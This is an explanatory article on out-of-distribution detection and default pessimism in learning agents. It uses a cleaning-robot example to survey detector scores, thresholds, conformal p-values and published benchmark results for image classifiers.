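# Out-of-distribution detection and default pessimism toward novel states in learning agents

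## What is an unfamiliar state, and why treat it as dangerous?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that a machine-learning system has encountered something unlike its training data. A learning agent can respond with default pessimism, which means assigning low value to states or actions because they are unfamiliar, even without evidence that they are harmful. An agent that combines the two will stop, ask for help or switch to a cautious routine when its surroundings no longer resemble its experience. This is meant to help it avoid some dangers that its designers could not foresee and its training data did not cover.

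The agents discussed here learn by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent takes an action in the environment's current state, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward. The training distribution describes how often different states, actions and outcomes occur during training, and the deployment distribution describes how often they occur once the agent is in use. Much of classical learning theory assumes that the two distributions are identical. This assumption is fragile for an agent that acts because, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*, each action helps determine what the agent observes next.

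*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), an early agenda of practical research problems, introduced distributional shift with the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in factories and now works in an office. Harsh cleaning materials that worked well on factory floors could ruin an office, and a robot that had never encountered a pet might try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in new conditions to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or turn to a human. Systems at the time tended not to detect their own poor performance. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean audio did badly on noisy audio but still assigned high confidence to its output.

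### Why risk aversion alone does not help

Engineers can train an agent to avoid bad outcomes rather than to perform well on average. Amodei and colleagues list several ways to do this: optimising worst-case performance, keeping the probability of very bad performance small, or penalising variance. These methods only reweight outcomes that the agent has observed or that its model of the world can produce, so they can't account for any others.

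Suppose that on one night in 10,000 a floor panel is open, the robot's solvent reaches a cable and a fire starts. If training lasts 1,000 nights, the chance that no fire occurs is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Suppose also that the engineers train the robot to maximize its average reward over the worst 5% of nights, a criterion known as conditional value at risk. With 1,000 nights, this is the mean of the 50 lowest total rewards. If no fire occurs, the worst 50 nights involve only failures like spilled buckets and missed corners, so the mean is the same whether the penalty for a fire is a thousand points or a billion. The same is true if the engineers use only the single worst night.

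In the remaining tenth of cases, the estimate is too pessimistic. Fires actually make up 0.2% of the worst 5% of nights, but a single fire in the sample is one of its 50 worst nights, or 2%. A fleet of 30 robots works almost 11,000 nights a year, which gives it about a two in three chance of at least one fire. More training would help, but it takes about 30,000 nights to have a 95% chance of encountering a fire even once, and that fire would burn the building. A simulator avoids that damage, but it helps only if someone thought to include fires.

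An agent's data do not contain the value of a state it has never visited, so the agent must estimate or assume one. A neural network will extrapolate a value. Some exploration methods deliberately assume a high one. For example, R-max, an algorithm that Amodei and colleagues mention as a common choice, treats unexplored actions optimistically so that the agent will try them. Default pessimism assumes a low value. The argument for pessimism is that a needless stop loses only a few minutes, while a fire is irreversible.

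This works only if something visibly new accompanies the danger. If the robot can see the open panel, and no panel was open during training, the state before the fire is already unfamiliar, and the robot can back away without knowing anything about fires. If the cable is hidden under a floor that looks the same as it does every night, the robot sees nothing unfamiliar to react to.

### What makes a state unfamiliar

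Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, give three reasons a state may be unfamiliar to an agent. The environment may have changed since training, as when a robot trained in a factory is moved to an office with carpets and a cat. The agent may have explored too little, as when the factory always had a loading ramp but the robot never went near it. Or the model may have learned too little from what it did see, for example because the network was too small or later training overwrote an earlier lesson. Haider and colleagues call the last two cases known unknowns, since more work in the training environment could uncover them. A change after training is an unknown unknown, a condition that the designers did not foresee and the training data do not contain. The term also appears in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. Unknown unknowns are hard to test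 because a disturbance is no longer unforeseen once a tester has written it down, so every experiment on them uses stand-ins.

Some authors draw the line more tightly. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into the factors that generate it,

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′),

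where s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. The first factor matters only at the start of an episode. A distributional shift, for them, requires a change in at least one of the five: where the robot starts, how its camera renders the scene, how its hardware executes the policy, how the floor responds to its wheels, or how its work earns reward. By that standard the loading ramp is a gap in coverage and no shift at all. The robot is ignorant of it all the same. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, make the related point that a model can fail on rare inputs even when the training and deployment distributions are identical, because a finite sample represents rare inputs badly. They also note that the field has no agreed definition of "out of distribution", or OOD. The workable meaning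 is "unlike the training data, in a sense that one has to specify", and the candidates differ a good deal.

Under the strictest definition, a state, transition or episode is unfamiliar unless exactly the same one occurred in training. Haider and colleagues see the appeal of this definition for safety, because the agent's behaviour in every familiar case has already been recorded. But a camera never produces the same image twice, so a robot that stops in unfamiliar states would never move.

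Under a looser definition, a state is unfamiliar if it is far from every state seen in training, for example by the straight-line distance between two lists of sensor readings. But distance in raw readings is a poor measure of which differences matter. A brighter lamp changes every pixel in a camera image, while a cat asleep among grey rags changes only a few, even though the cat matters more.

Another definition uses the environment's dynamics. The agent predicts the next state from its current state and action, and a large prediction error marks the transition as unfamiliar. This detects a freshly waxed floor that looks like any other, but only once the robot moves and its wheels slip. Wibowo and colleagues give an example of a change that observations alone can hide. Suppose the robot starts on the left side of the building with probability 0.7 in training and 0.3 in deployment, and its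 camera is mounted in deployment so that left and right are swapped. It still sees "left" 70% of the time, so the change may become apparent only when the robot moves and the image moves the wrong way.

Meaning is harder to measure. The cat matters because it is an animal, whatever its pixels look like, and Haider and colleagues know of no universal method for quantifying that kind of similarity. The terms are confusing here too, because "semantic" is used in two ways. In image recognition, "semantic shift" means new content, such as a new class of object, and "covariate shift" means new lighting or weather. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call an anomaly semantic when it changes the environment's dynamics and sensory when it changes only the agent's observations. Finally, the task can be new even when the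 building is unchanged. A robot that has only mopped floors will have to move its arm into new positions to wipe windows.

A detector built on one of these definitions can miss novelty under another, and each definition still needs a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The data don't determine at which step the photographs first left the training distribution.

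### Unfamiliar, random and harmful

Unfamiliarity is different from randomness, though the two are easy to confuse. If the robot has slipped on 300 of 1,000 crossings of wet tiles, whether it will slip on the next one is uncertain, and another thousand crossings would barely reduce that uncertainty. Its uncertainty about polished marble, where it has never driven, is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and a few careful trials would reduce it. A criterion that penalises observed variance steers the robot away from wet tiles but not from marble, because there are no marble crossings from which to measure variance.

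A state can be new without being harmful, as a yellow carpet is. The forklift crossing in the factory is a likely place for the robot to be crushed, even though the robot knows it very well. Haider and colleagues, who tried detectors on a simulated robot arm, state that an unknown situation does not necessarily lead to a harmful decision.

Guérin and colleagues measured a version of this gap for image classifiers. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every new image and accepts every familiar one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would stop. When the new images showed classes of objects that the classifier had never learned, the detector stopped a median of less than 93% of errors across 18 experiments. The remaining errors were mistakes on familiar images. For altered images and deliberate attacks, the detector stopped a smaller share of errors and also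 discarded many correct answers. The exact shares depend on the mix of new and familiar images in the test, and a wrong label is much less serious than a fire. Still, the experiments show that even perfect novelty detection can miss errors.

For this reason, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a study of runway detection for landing aircraft, distinguishes three kinds of monitor. For the cleaning robot, the first would detect conditions the robot wasn't designed for, such as a rainy terrace. The second, which is OOD detection proper, would detect inputs unlike the training data, such as the cat. The third would detect inputs the model gets wrong, such as a black doormat that the robot has passed a hundred times and the model still misclassifies as a hole.

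### A score, a threshold and a response

In practice the approach has three parts: a detector, a threshold and a response. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input, transition or trajectory is; in Mittag and colleagues' framework, it returns one score per time step. A score that crosses the threshold raises an alarm. Engineers have no samples of unforeseen states, so they usually set the threshold from familiar data alone. Haider and colleagues, for example, set it so that 99% of familiar validation data passed. After an alarm, the system may abstain, which means that it declines to predict or act, or it may hand control to a fallback behaviour. For a self-driving car, Nasvytis and colleagues suggest parking at the side of the road. The fallback must also be safe in the new state. Standing still, for example, suits a robot on an unknown carpet but not one in the path of a forklift.

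These parts come from older work in statistics. The reject option in classification lets a classifier withhold its answer when its confidence is low. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and withholding has a loss of c, a guess that is right with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should withhold whenever p is below 1 − c. If c is 0.1, it should answer only when p is at least 0.9. The rule is sound if the probabilities are accurate, but a classifier whose only labels are "rag" and "bucket" must divide all its probability between them, so it may label a cat a rag with 97% confidence. Novelty detection instead models normal data and flags whatever fits the model badly. One of its methods, which Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until the total is large enough to trigger an alarm, and it is still one of the eight detectors that Mittag and colleagues compare.

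To see how researchers grade detectors, suppose engineers test the robot's detector on 1,000 familiar moments and 100 unfamiliar ones, at three different thresholds.

| Threshold set to | Familiar, flagged | Familiar, passed | Unfamiliar, flagged | Unfamiliar, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass 99% of familiar moments | 10 | 990 | 60 | 40 |
| pass 95% of familiar moments | 50 | 950 | 70 | 30 |
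| catch 95% of unfamiliar moments | 200 | 800 | 95 | 5 |

The false alarm rate is the share of familiar cases that the detector flags, which is 1%, 5% and 20% in the three rows of the table. FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar cases, so this detector's FPR95 is 20%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, is the probability that a random unfamiliar case scores higher than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect detector. It also equals the area under the curve that plots the share of unfamiliar cases caught against the false alarm rate, and drawing that curve with straight lines through the table's three rows gives about 0.93. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still flag 20% of familiar cases at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

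Published FPR95 figures can refer to either of two opposite quantities. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat familiar inputs as positive, as does the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022). Their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, which is 30% for the robot, from the middle row. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another switch between the two definitions without explicitly saying so. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

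None of these measures reflects how rare unfamiliar moments are. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warn that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other. The table has one unfamiliar moment for every ten familiar ones. If only one moment in a thousand is unfamiliar in an office, the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar moments would produce 95 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones over 100,000 moments. The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per moment or per episode. At a rate of 1% per moment, 63% of episodes made up of a hundred familiar moments would contain at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent.

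## How can a neural network signal that an input is unfamiliar?

An image classifier has no output for "unfamiliar", so a detector must compute a score from what the network produces, such as its final outputs, internal activity or the disagreement between several copies of it. Researchers developed most of these scores for image classification, where they can easily test a score by training a network on one collection of images and then showing it another. Many policy networks have the same form as a classifier, with actions in place of labels, so researchers can apply the same scores to them.

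### Scores from the network's outputs

Suppose the cleaning robot's classifier has three labels: rag, bucket and mop. For each image x the network computes one number per label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, f₃ into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The simplest familiarity score is the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Training raises the probability of the correct label on familiar images, so the top probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar ones. The score is useful only for comparing images, though. One classifier of handwritten digits gave random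 noise an average confidence of 91%, but it usually gave real digits even higher confidence, so ranking images by confidence still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. Say an image of a rag produces the logits (10, 2, 1) and an image of a cat produces (3, −5, −6). Each of the cat's logits is 7 lower than the rag's, so the probabilities are identical, and the classifier labels both images "rag" with probability 0.9995.

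The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The rag has an energy of about −10 and the cat about −3, so any threshold between these values separates them. The log of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. This sum is −0.0005 for both images because adding the largest logit cancels the difference in energy. Liu and colleagues found a similar pair of real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

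Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images by raising the logit of the correct label. But the training loss, −f_y + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), stays the same if every logit rises by the same amount, so it does not directly set their overall level, which affects the energy. The evidence for the energy score is therefore mostly experimental. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the softmax score also accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones and the energy score accepted 33%, averaged over six test collections. The energy score had the lower AUROC on two of the six. Neither score can detect an unfamiliar image that produces the same logits as a familiar one.

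Newer methods recover information from earlier in the network. Many image networks have channels that each respond to some pattern at every position in the image, and the network averages each channel over all positions before computing the logits. A channel with responses of 0, 0, 0 and 8 at four positions then has the same average as one with 2, 2, 2 and 2. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) takes a statistic of each channel before averaging, such as the maximum or the standard deviation. It caps extreme values, sums over the channels and multiplies an existing score by the result. In the paper's own tests on CIFAR-10 with one network, energy alone accepted 35.5% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Combining energy with the maximum reduced this to 16.6%. The method improved much less on its rivals when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100,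 a similar collection with different classes.

### Distances between features

The layer just before the logits produces a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them. Distance-based detectors measure how far a new input's features lie from those of the training data. Comparing features avoids some of the problems with comparing raw pixels, since a brighter lamp may change many pixels but barely change the features.

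Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation against the normal variation in that direction. If h(x) is the feature list, μ_c the average feature list for class c, and Σ the covariance matrix that describes how features vary within classes, the score is

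d(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently among rags with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A deviation of 1 in the first feature adds (1/2)² = 0.25 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds (1/0.1)² = 100. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, a lower score means a higher probability density under the nearest class.

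Lee and colleagues motivate the Gaussian assumption by pointing out that classes that satisfy it would lead to exactly the softmax formula. But a softmax classifier can have features of any shape. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on a trained network's features and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class.

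They replaced it with a direct comparison to the training examples. Their detector scales every feature list to length 1, giving z, and finds the distance to the k-th closest training example:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

For CIFAR-10, k was 50. With a k above 1, a single odd training image cannot make everything near it look familiar. On the same network and at the usual threshold, nearest neighbours accepted 29% of unfamiliar images on average, and Mahalanobis distance accepted 38%. Which method did better depended on the images. Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of house numbers, against 28% for nearest neighbours, but 84% of photographs of places, against 48%.

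The nearest-neighbour detector must store the features of its training examples, while the Mahalanobis detector needs only averages and a covariance matrix. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, propose a detector whose storage needs fall in between. They group similar training images within each class and record the minimum and maximum of many internal measurements for each group. A new input is compared with the best-fitting group in its predicted class, and its score is the number of measurements that fall outside that group's ranges. This gives a graded score across several layers, whereas earlier detectors of this type checked one layer and returned only "inside" or "outside".

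These methods can also monitor a policy's inputs. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) treated each action of an Atari-playing agent as a class and computed the Mahalanobis distance from the current state's features to the nearest action's average. Because some of the states used for fitting may be corrupted, they also tried a robust version that estimates the average and covariance from the most tightly clustered subset of the data.

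All of these detectors depend on what information about the input the network's features retain. A network trained only to distinguish rags, buckets and mops may represent a rag as something low, soft and grey. A sleeping grey cat could then have the same features as a typical rag, and no distance measure on those features would separate them.

### Disagreement between networks

Another approach trains several networks for the same task and measures how much their predictions differ. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five networks. Each learns from all the training data, but starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different random order. When the networks predict a quantity, each gives a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m² for the noise it expects. The combined variance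 is

σ*² = average of σ_m² + average of (μ_m − μ*)²,

where μ* is the average of the means. The first term estimates randomness in the world. The second measures disagreement, and serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the networks predict the robot's stopping distance from its speed, and training covered speeds up to 1 metre per second. Many different curves fit that data equally well. Training keeps every network's predictions close to the data below 1 metre per second, but nothing makes them agree at 3 metres per second. There, the networks' different starting points can lead to predictions anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4 metres.

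The five networks can also agree and be wrong. If the true stopping distance is 0.2 metres at 1 metre per second and grows with the square of speed, it is 1.8 metres at 3 metres per second. Networks built from the common ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, eventually extrapolate in straight lines. If all five continue the curve's slope from the edge of the data, they will all predict about 1 metre, and the robot will brake too late and hit a wall. The networks share an architecture, a dataset and a training method, so they can share mistakes. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Engineers have to test whether the members actually differ on unfamiliar inputs.

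For classifiers, the usual measure of disagreement is the mutual information,

I = H(average of p_m) − average of H(p_m),

where p_m is the m-th network's list of probabilities and H is entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and, with two labels, 1 bit for an even split. The table gives three cases with two networks and two labels, rag and bucket.

| Probability of "rag", first network | Probability of "rag", second network | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
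|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

If the object is a cat, the disagreement score is high only in the first case. In the second, both networks' predictions are uncertain, which is a warning sign that the score doesn't reflect. In the third, both networks classify the cat as a rag with high confidence.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks on 200 classes of photographs and tested them on nine unfamiliar collections. Disagreement among the networks had an average AUROC of 0.83, worse than the 0.86 for the entropy of a single network's predictions. Each network tended to be unsure about unfamiliar photographs, which left little room for confident disagreement. Disagreement did best on images that other researchers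 had chosen because a network made confident predictions about them. Averaging the five networks' energy scores worked best overall, at 0.90. Xia and Bouganis conclude that ensembles help mainly because five imperfect detectors make different mistakes, which averaging reduces.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found something similar for new or distorted photographs of classes the networks were trained on. Disagreement among the networks rose on these photographs, but hardly more than their individual uncertainty would predict. A single larger network gave much the same benefit as an ensemble.

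In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) try to explain what disagreement measures. They separate uncertainty due to the particular training sample from uncertainty due to random choices during training. A standard ensemble varies only the random choices, but in their experiments those choices accounted for most of the total uncertainty, which would explain why ensembles work as well as they do. However, their theory assumes that some setting of the network's weights gives the true probabilities, and no setting can do that for a cat when the only labels are rag, bucket and mop.

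The networks in an ensemble can also be trained directly to disagree. One method rewards them for fitting the same training data while giving different answers on a separate set of unfamiliar examples. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) builds on this method and removes the need for the separate set.

Dropout can substitute for an ensemble and requires training only one network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, usually only during training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during use, running the same input through the network many times and measuring the spread of the answers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe this as an ensemble whose members share their weights. Because the members come from the same training run, they can all make the same mistake.

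### Reconstruction and density

Some detectors model the inputs themselves. An autoencoder compresses an image x into a short code, c(x), and then tries to rebuild the image as g(c(x)). Its score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − g(c(x))‖². A code that works for rags and buckets should leave out some of what is needed to rebuild a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a component of this kind to a classifier and used reconstruction quality to help detect abnormal inputs, which beat their softmax baseline on some tasks but not all. The error depends on an image's complexity as well as its novelty. A blank white wall is easy to rebuild even if the robot has never encountered one, while a cluttered but familiar storeroom is hard.

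A density model estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, and the unfamiliarity score is −log p(x). Even a perfect model can give an unfamiliar input a low score. Suppose training images have 1,000 pixels, each varying independently around mid-grey with a standard Gaussian distribution. A uniform grey image has the highest density. A typical image has deviations whose squares add up to about 1,000, so its log density is about 500 lower. A uniform grey image would almost never occur in training, but it would score as more familiar than any training image. Flagging unusually high densities as well would fix this case. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that densities from deep generative models are unreliable for OOD detection, and they offer the energy score as a way to avoid fitting such a model.

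### Training on auxiliary outliers

None of the classifiers so far had any reason to respond in a particular way to unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure gives them one. Engineers collect a large and varied set of auxiliary images that belong to none of the known classes, and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the labels on those images. The training loss becomes

classification loss on familiar images + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σⱼ log p(j | x)],

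where K is the number of labels and λ sets the weight of the second part. If a cat is among the outliers, the logits (3, −5, −6) give a penalty of about 5.7, while equal logits give the minimum, log 3 or about 1.1.

Liu and colleagues did the same with energy. They penalise a familiar image whose energy is above a limit m_in and an outlier whose energy is below a limit m_out:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))².

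With limits of −9 and −4, the rag at −10 and the cat at −3 would incur no penalty, while an outlier at −6 would incur a penalty of 4. The training outliers came from a huge collection of small web images, excluding any that appeared in the CIFAR collections. This training reduced the share of unfamiliar images that the CIFAR-10 network accepted from 33% to 3.3%. With the softmax version of outlier exposure, the share was 8.5%.

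This is a big improvement, but it depends on how well what the network learns from the auxiliary images applies to whatever the robot meets. Engineers can add images of things they anticipate, such as cats. For anything they don't anticipate, they have to hope that it resembles something in the collection, or that the network has learned a general response to anything outside its classes. Tests on other image collections can't show whether that response extends to a camera fault or an unusual arrangement of familiar objects.

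### From a score to an alarm

The simplest threshold for any of these scores is a percentile of the scores on familiar data, such as the 99th for a false alarm rate of 1%. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets a nearest-neighbour threshold this way, using the same reference data for both the comparison and the percentile. If the network also trained on those data, their features can be closer together than those of new images of the same kind, and too many ordinary new images would then trigger alarms. Computing the percentile on held-out data, which the network did not train on and the detector does not use for comparison, avoids this problem.

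Zhang and colleagues instead derive the threshold from theory. If the features are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the correct class average follows a chi-squared distribution. With ten features and a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold is 23.2. If the features are not Gaussian, the actual rate could be well above or below 1%.

A conformal p-value needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of n held-out familiar inputs, with higher scores meaning less familiar, and let s be the score of a new input. Then

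p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm when p is at most α, the chosen false alarm rate. With 999 held-out inputs and α = 0.01, it raises an alarm when at most nine of them score as high as the new one. With only 50 held-out inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so an alarm at the 1% level is impossible.

The guarantee comes from symmetry. Suppose the new input is familiar and exchangeable with the n held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it ranks in the top 1% is at most 1%, even if the network or the score is poor. This bound is an average over possible held-out sets. For one set of 999 independent inputs and a continuous score, the long-run false alarm rate will usually be between about 0.5%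 and 1.7%.

A robot's data can easily violate the assumption. Consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so 999 frames from one evening contain much less information than 999 frames from different evenings. If all the frames come from winter, ordinary summer sunlight may trigger alarms all day. Engineers could hold out whole evenings and compute one score per evening, but they would then need at least 99 evenings to raise an alarm at the 1% level.

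Running several detectors together also increases false alarms. If five detectors each have a false alarm rate of 1%, up to 5% of familiar inputs could trigger at least one of them. Setting each detector's rate to 0.2% keeps the combined rate at or below 1% but makes each detector less sensitive.

The guarantee covers only familiar inputs. A detector that assigned random scores, regardless of the camera image, would satisfy it with a false alarm rate of 1% but miss 99% of the cats.

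## How often do neural networks miss unfamiliar inputs, and why?

The share of unfamiliar inputs a network misses depends mainly on how closely they resemble its training data. Researchers who test image classifiers therefore separate near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which don't. For a classifier of rags, buckets and mops, a towel would be near-OOD and a forest would be far-OOD. On large benchmarks, the best detectors catch most far-OOD inputs with a moderate number of false alarms, but they perform much worse on near-OOD ones.

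### Results on standard image benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under a common protocol. One of its benchmarks treats CIFAR-10 as familiar. The near inputs are photographs of other objects, and the far inputs are digits, textures and scenes. Another benchmark treats ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, as familiar. Its near inputs include 49,000 images from 980 other categories. FPR95 here measures false alarms, not misses.

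In 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues compiled the results in the table under the same protocol. The bounding-box detector is their own. SCALE rescales the network's internal activity before computing a score.

| Familiar images | Detector | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 0.88 | 48% | 0.91 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 50% | 0.90 | 32% |
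| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 34% | 0.93 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bounding boxes | 0.91 | 34% | 0.95 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | SCALE | 0.85 | – | 0.86 | – |
| ImageNet-1K | Softmax | 0.76 | 66% | 0.85 | 51% |
| ImageNet-1K | Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 85% | 0.74 | 63% |
| ImageNet-1K | Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 71% | 0.90 | 34% |
| ImageNet-1K | Bounding boxes | 0.79 | 66% | 0.95 | 22% |
| ImageNet-1K | SCALE | 0.81 | 60% | 0.97 | 17% |

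A detector with an FPR95 of 60% would make a robot nearly useless, because the robot would have to stop for 60 of every 100 familiar scenes to catch 95% of near inputs. Engineers would choose a less sensitive threshold and accept more misses. If familiar and unfamiliar scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 would miss about 65% of near inputs when limited to 5% false alarms. This is a rough estimate, but the same assumption implies an FPR95 of 65%, close to the measured 60%.

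Hassan and colleagues measured how often detection methods miss far inputs. They set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ImageNet photographs and averaged the miss rates over four commonly used test collections. The SCALE method missed 22% of unfamiliar images. Their own method missed 17% when they combined it with ReAct, which caps unusually strong activity inside the network.

No detector is best on every benchmark. SCALE has the highest AUROC in the table on ImageNet-1K but does worse than the plain softmax score on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across their larger set of methods, so a high rank on one benchmark is weak evidence that a detector will work well with a new camera in a new building.

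Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 test collections into near and far by content, but they sorted the ImageNet-1K collections by how badly detectors performed, so the near group for ImageNet-1K is harder partly by definition. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score did slightly better on near inputs (AUROC 0.80) than on far ones (0.78).

### Do larger pretrained networks close the gap?

More accurate classifiers aren't always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet-50, an older type of image network, with two vision transformers that classified ImageNet photographs about five percentage points more accurately. The transformers showed no clear advantage at detection, and some detection scores failed badly on them. ASH, which modifies the network's internal activity, had a far-OOD AUROC of 0.96 on ResNet-50, but Yahiaoui and colleagues report 0.52 and 0.45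 on the two transformers. An AUROC of 0.45 means ASH tended to rate unfamiliar images as slightly more familiar than familiar ones.

Pretraining on very large image collections helps more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, consistently beat a network of the same size trained only on labelled ImageNet photographs. CLIP, which learned to match images with text, did much better on far inputs, but its results on near inputs were mixed.

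In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a newer and larger network, DINOv3 ViT-L/16, on ImageNet-1K. With the softmax score, it had an AUROC of 0.82 on near inputs and 0.91 on far ones. Their improved training method raised these to 0.83 and 0.93. The best near result in the 2023 benchmark was 0.82, from a ResNet-50 trained on artificially altered photographs. Near detection had therefore barely improved, even though DINOv3 classified 88% of familiar images correctly, compared with 78% for the ResNet-50. A better scoring method might improve DINOv3's results, which all use softmax.

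Pretraining also changes what the test measures. A network pretrained on a huge dataset may have seen many of the supposedly unfamiliar objects, even if they have no label in the final task. A network that has seen thousands of towels can more easily recognise that a towel isn't on the list of labels. Good results on such a test therefore don't show that the network would notice something that was also missing from its pretraining data.

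### How test images can flatter a detector

Researchers choose which images count as unfamiliar, and some choices make the task too easy. Most earlier papers tested detectors on images that Zhang and colleagues class as "far". Some used collections such as LSUN-Resize, whose obvious processing artifacts let a detector flag the images without recognising anything new in their content. Zhang and colleagues excluded these collections, but Hassan and colleagues included LSUN-Resize when averaging their CIFAR results, including the 16.6% miss rate given earlier.

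Information about the test can also leak into the detector. According to Zhang and colleagues, detector settings in several early papers, including Lee and colleagues' paper on Mahalanobis distance, were tuned on the test images. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers could share classes with the test outliers, so a detector could learn to recognise those classes directly, as in ordinary classification. The newer version keeps the classes separate.

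Auxiliary outliers help most when they resemble the test outliers, even if the two sets share no classes. In the newer benchmark, outlier exposure raised the AUROC for near inputs on CIFAR-100 from 0.80 to 0.88. Its training outliers were similar to one of the near test collections. For far inputs, which looked quite different from the training outliers, its AUROC was 0.81, and several methods that used no outliers did better.

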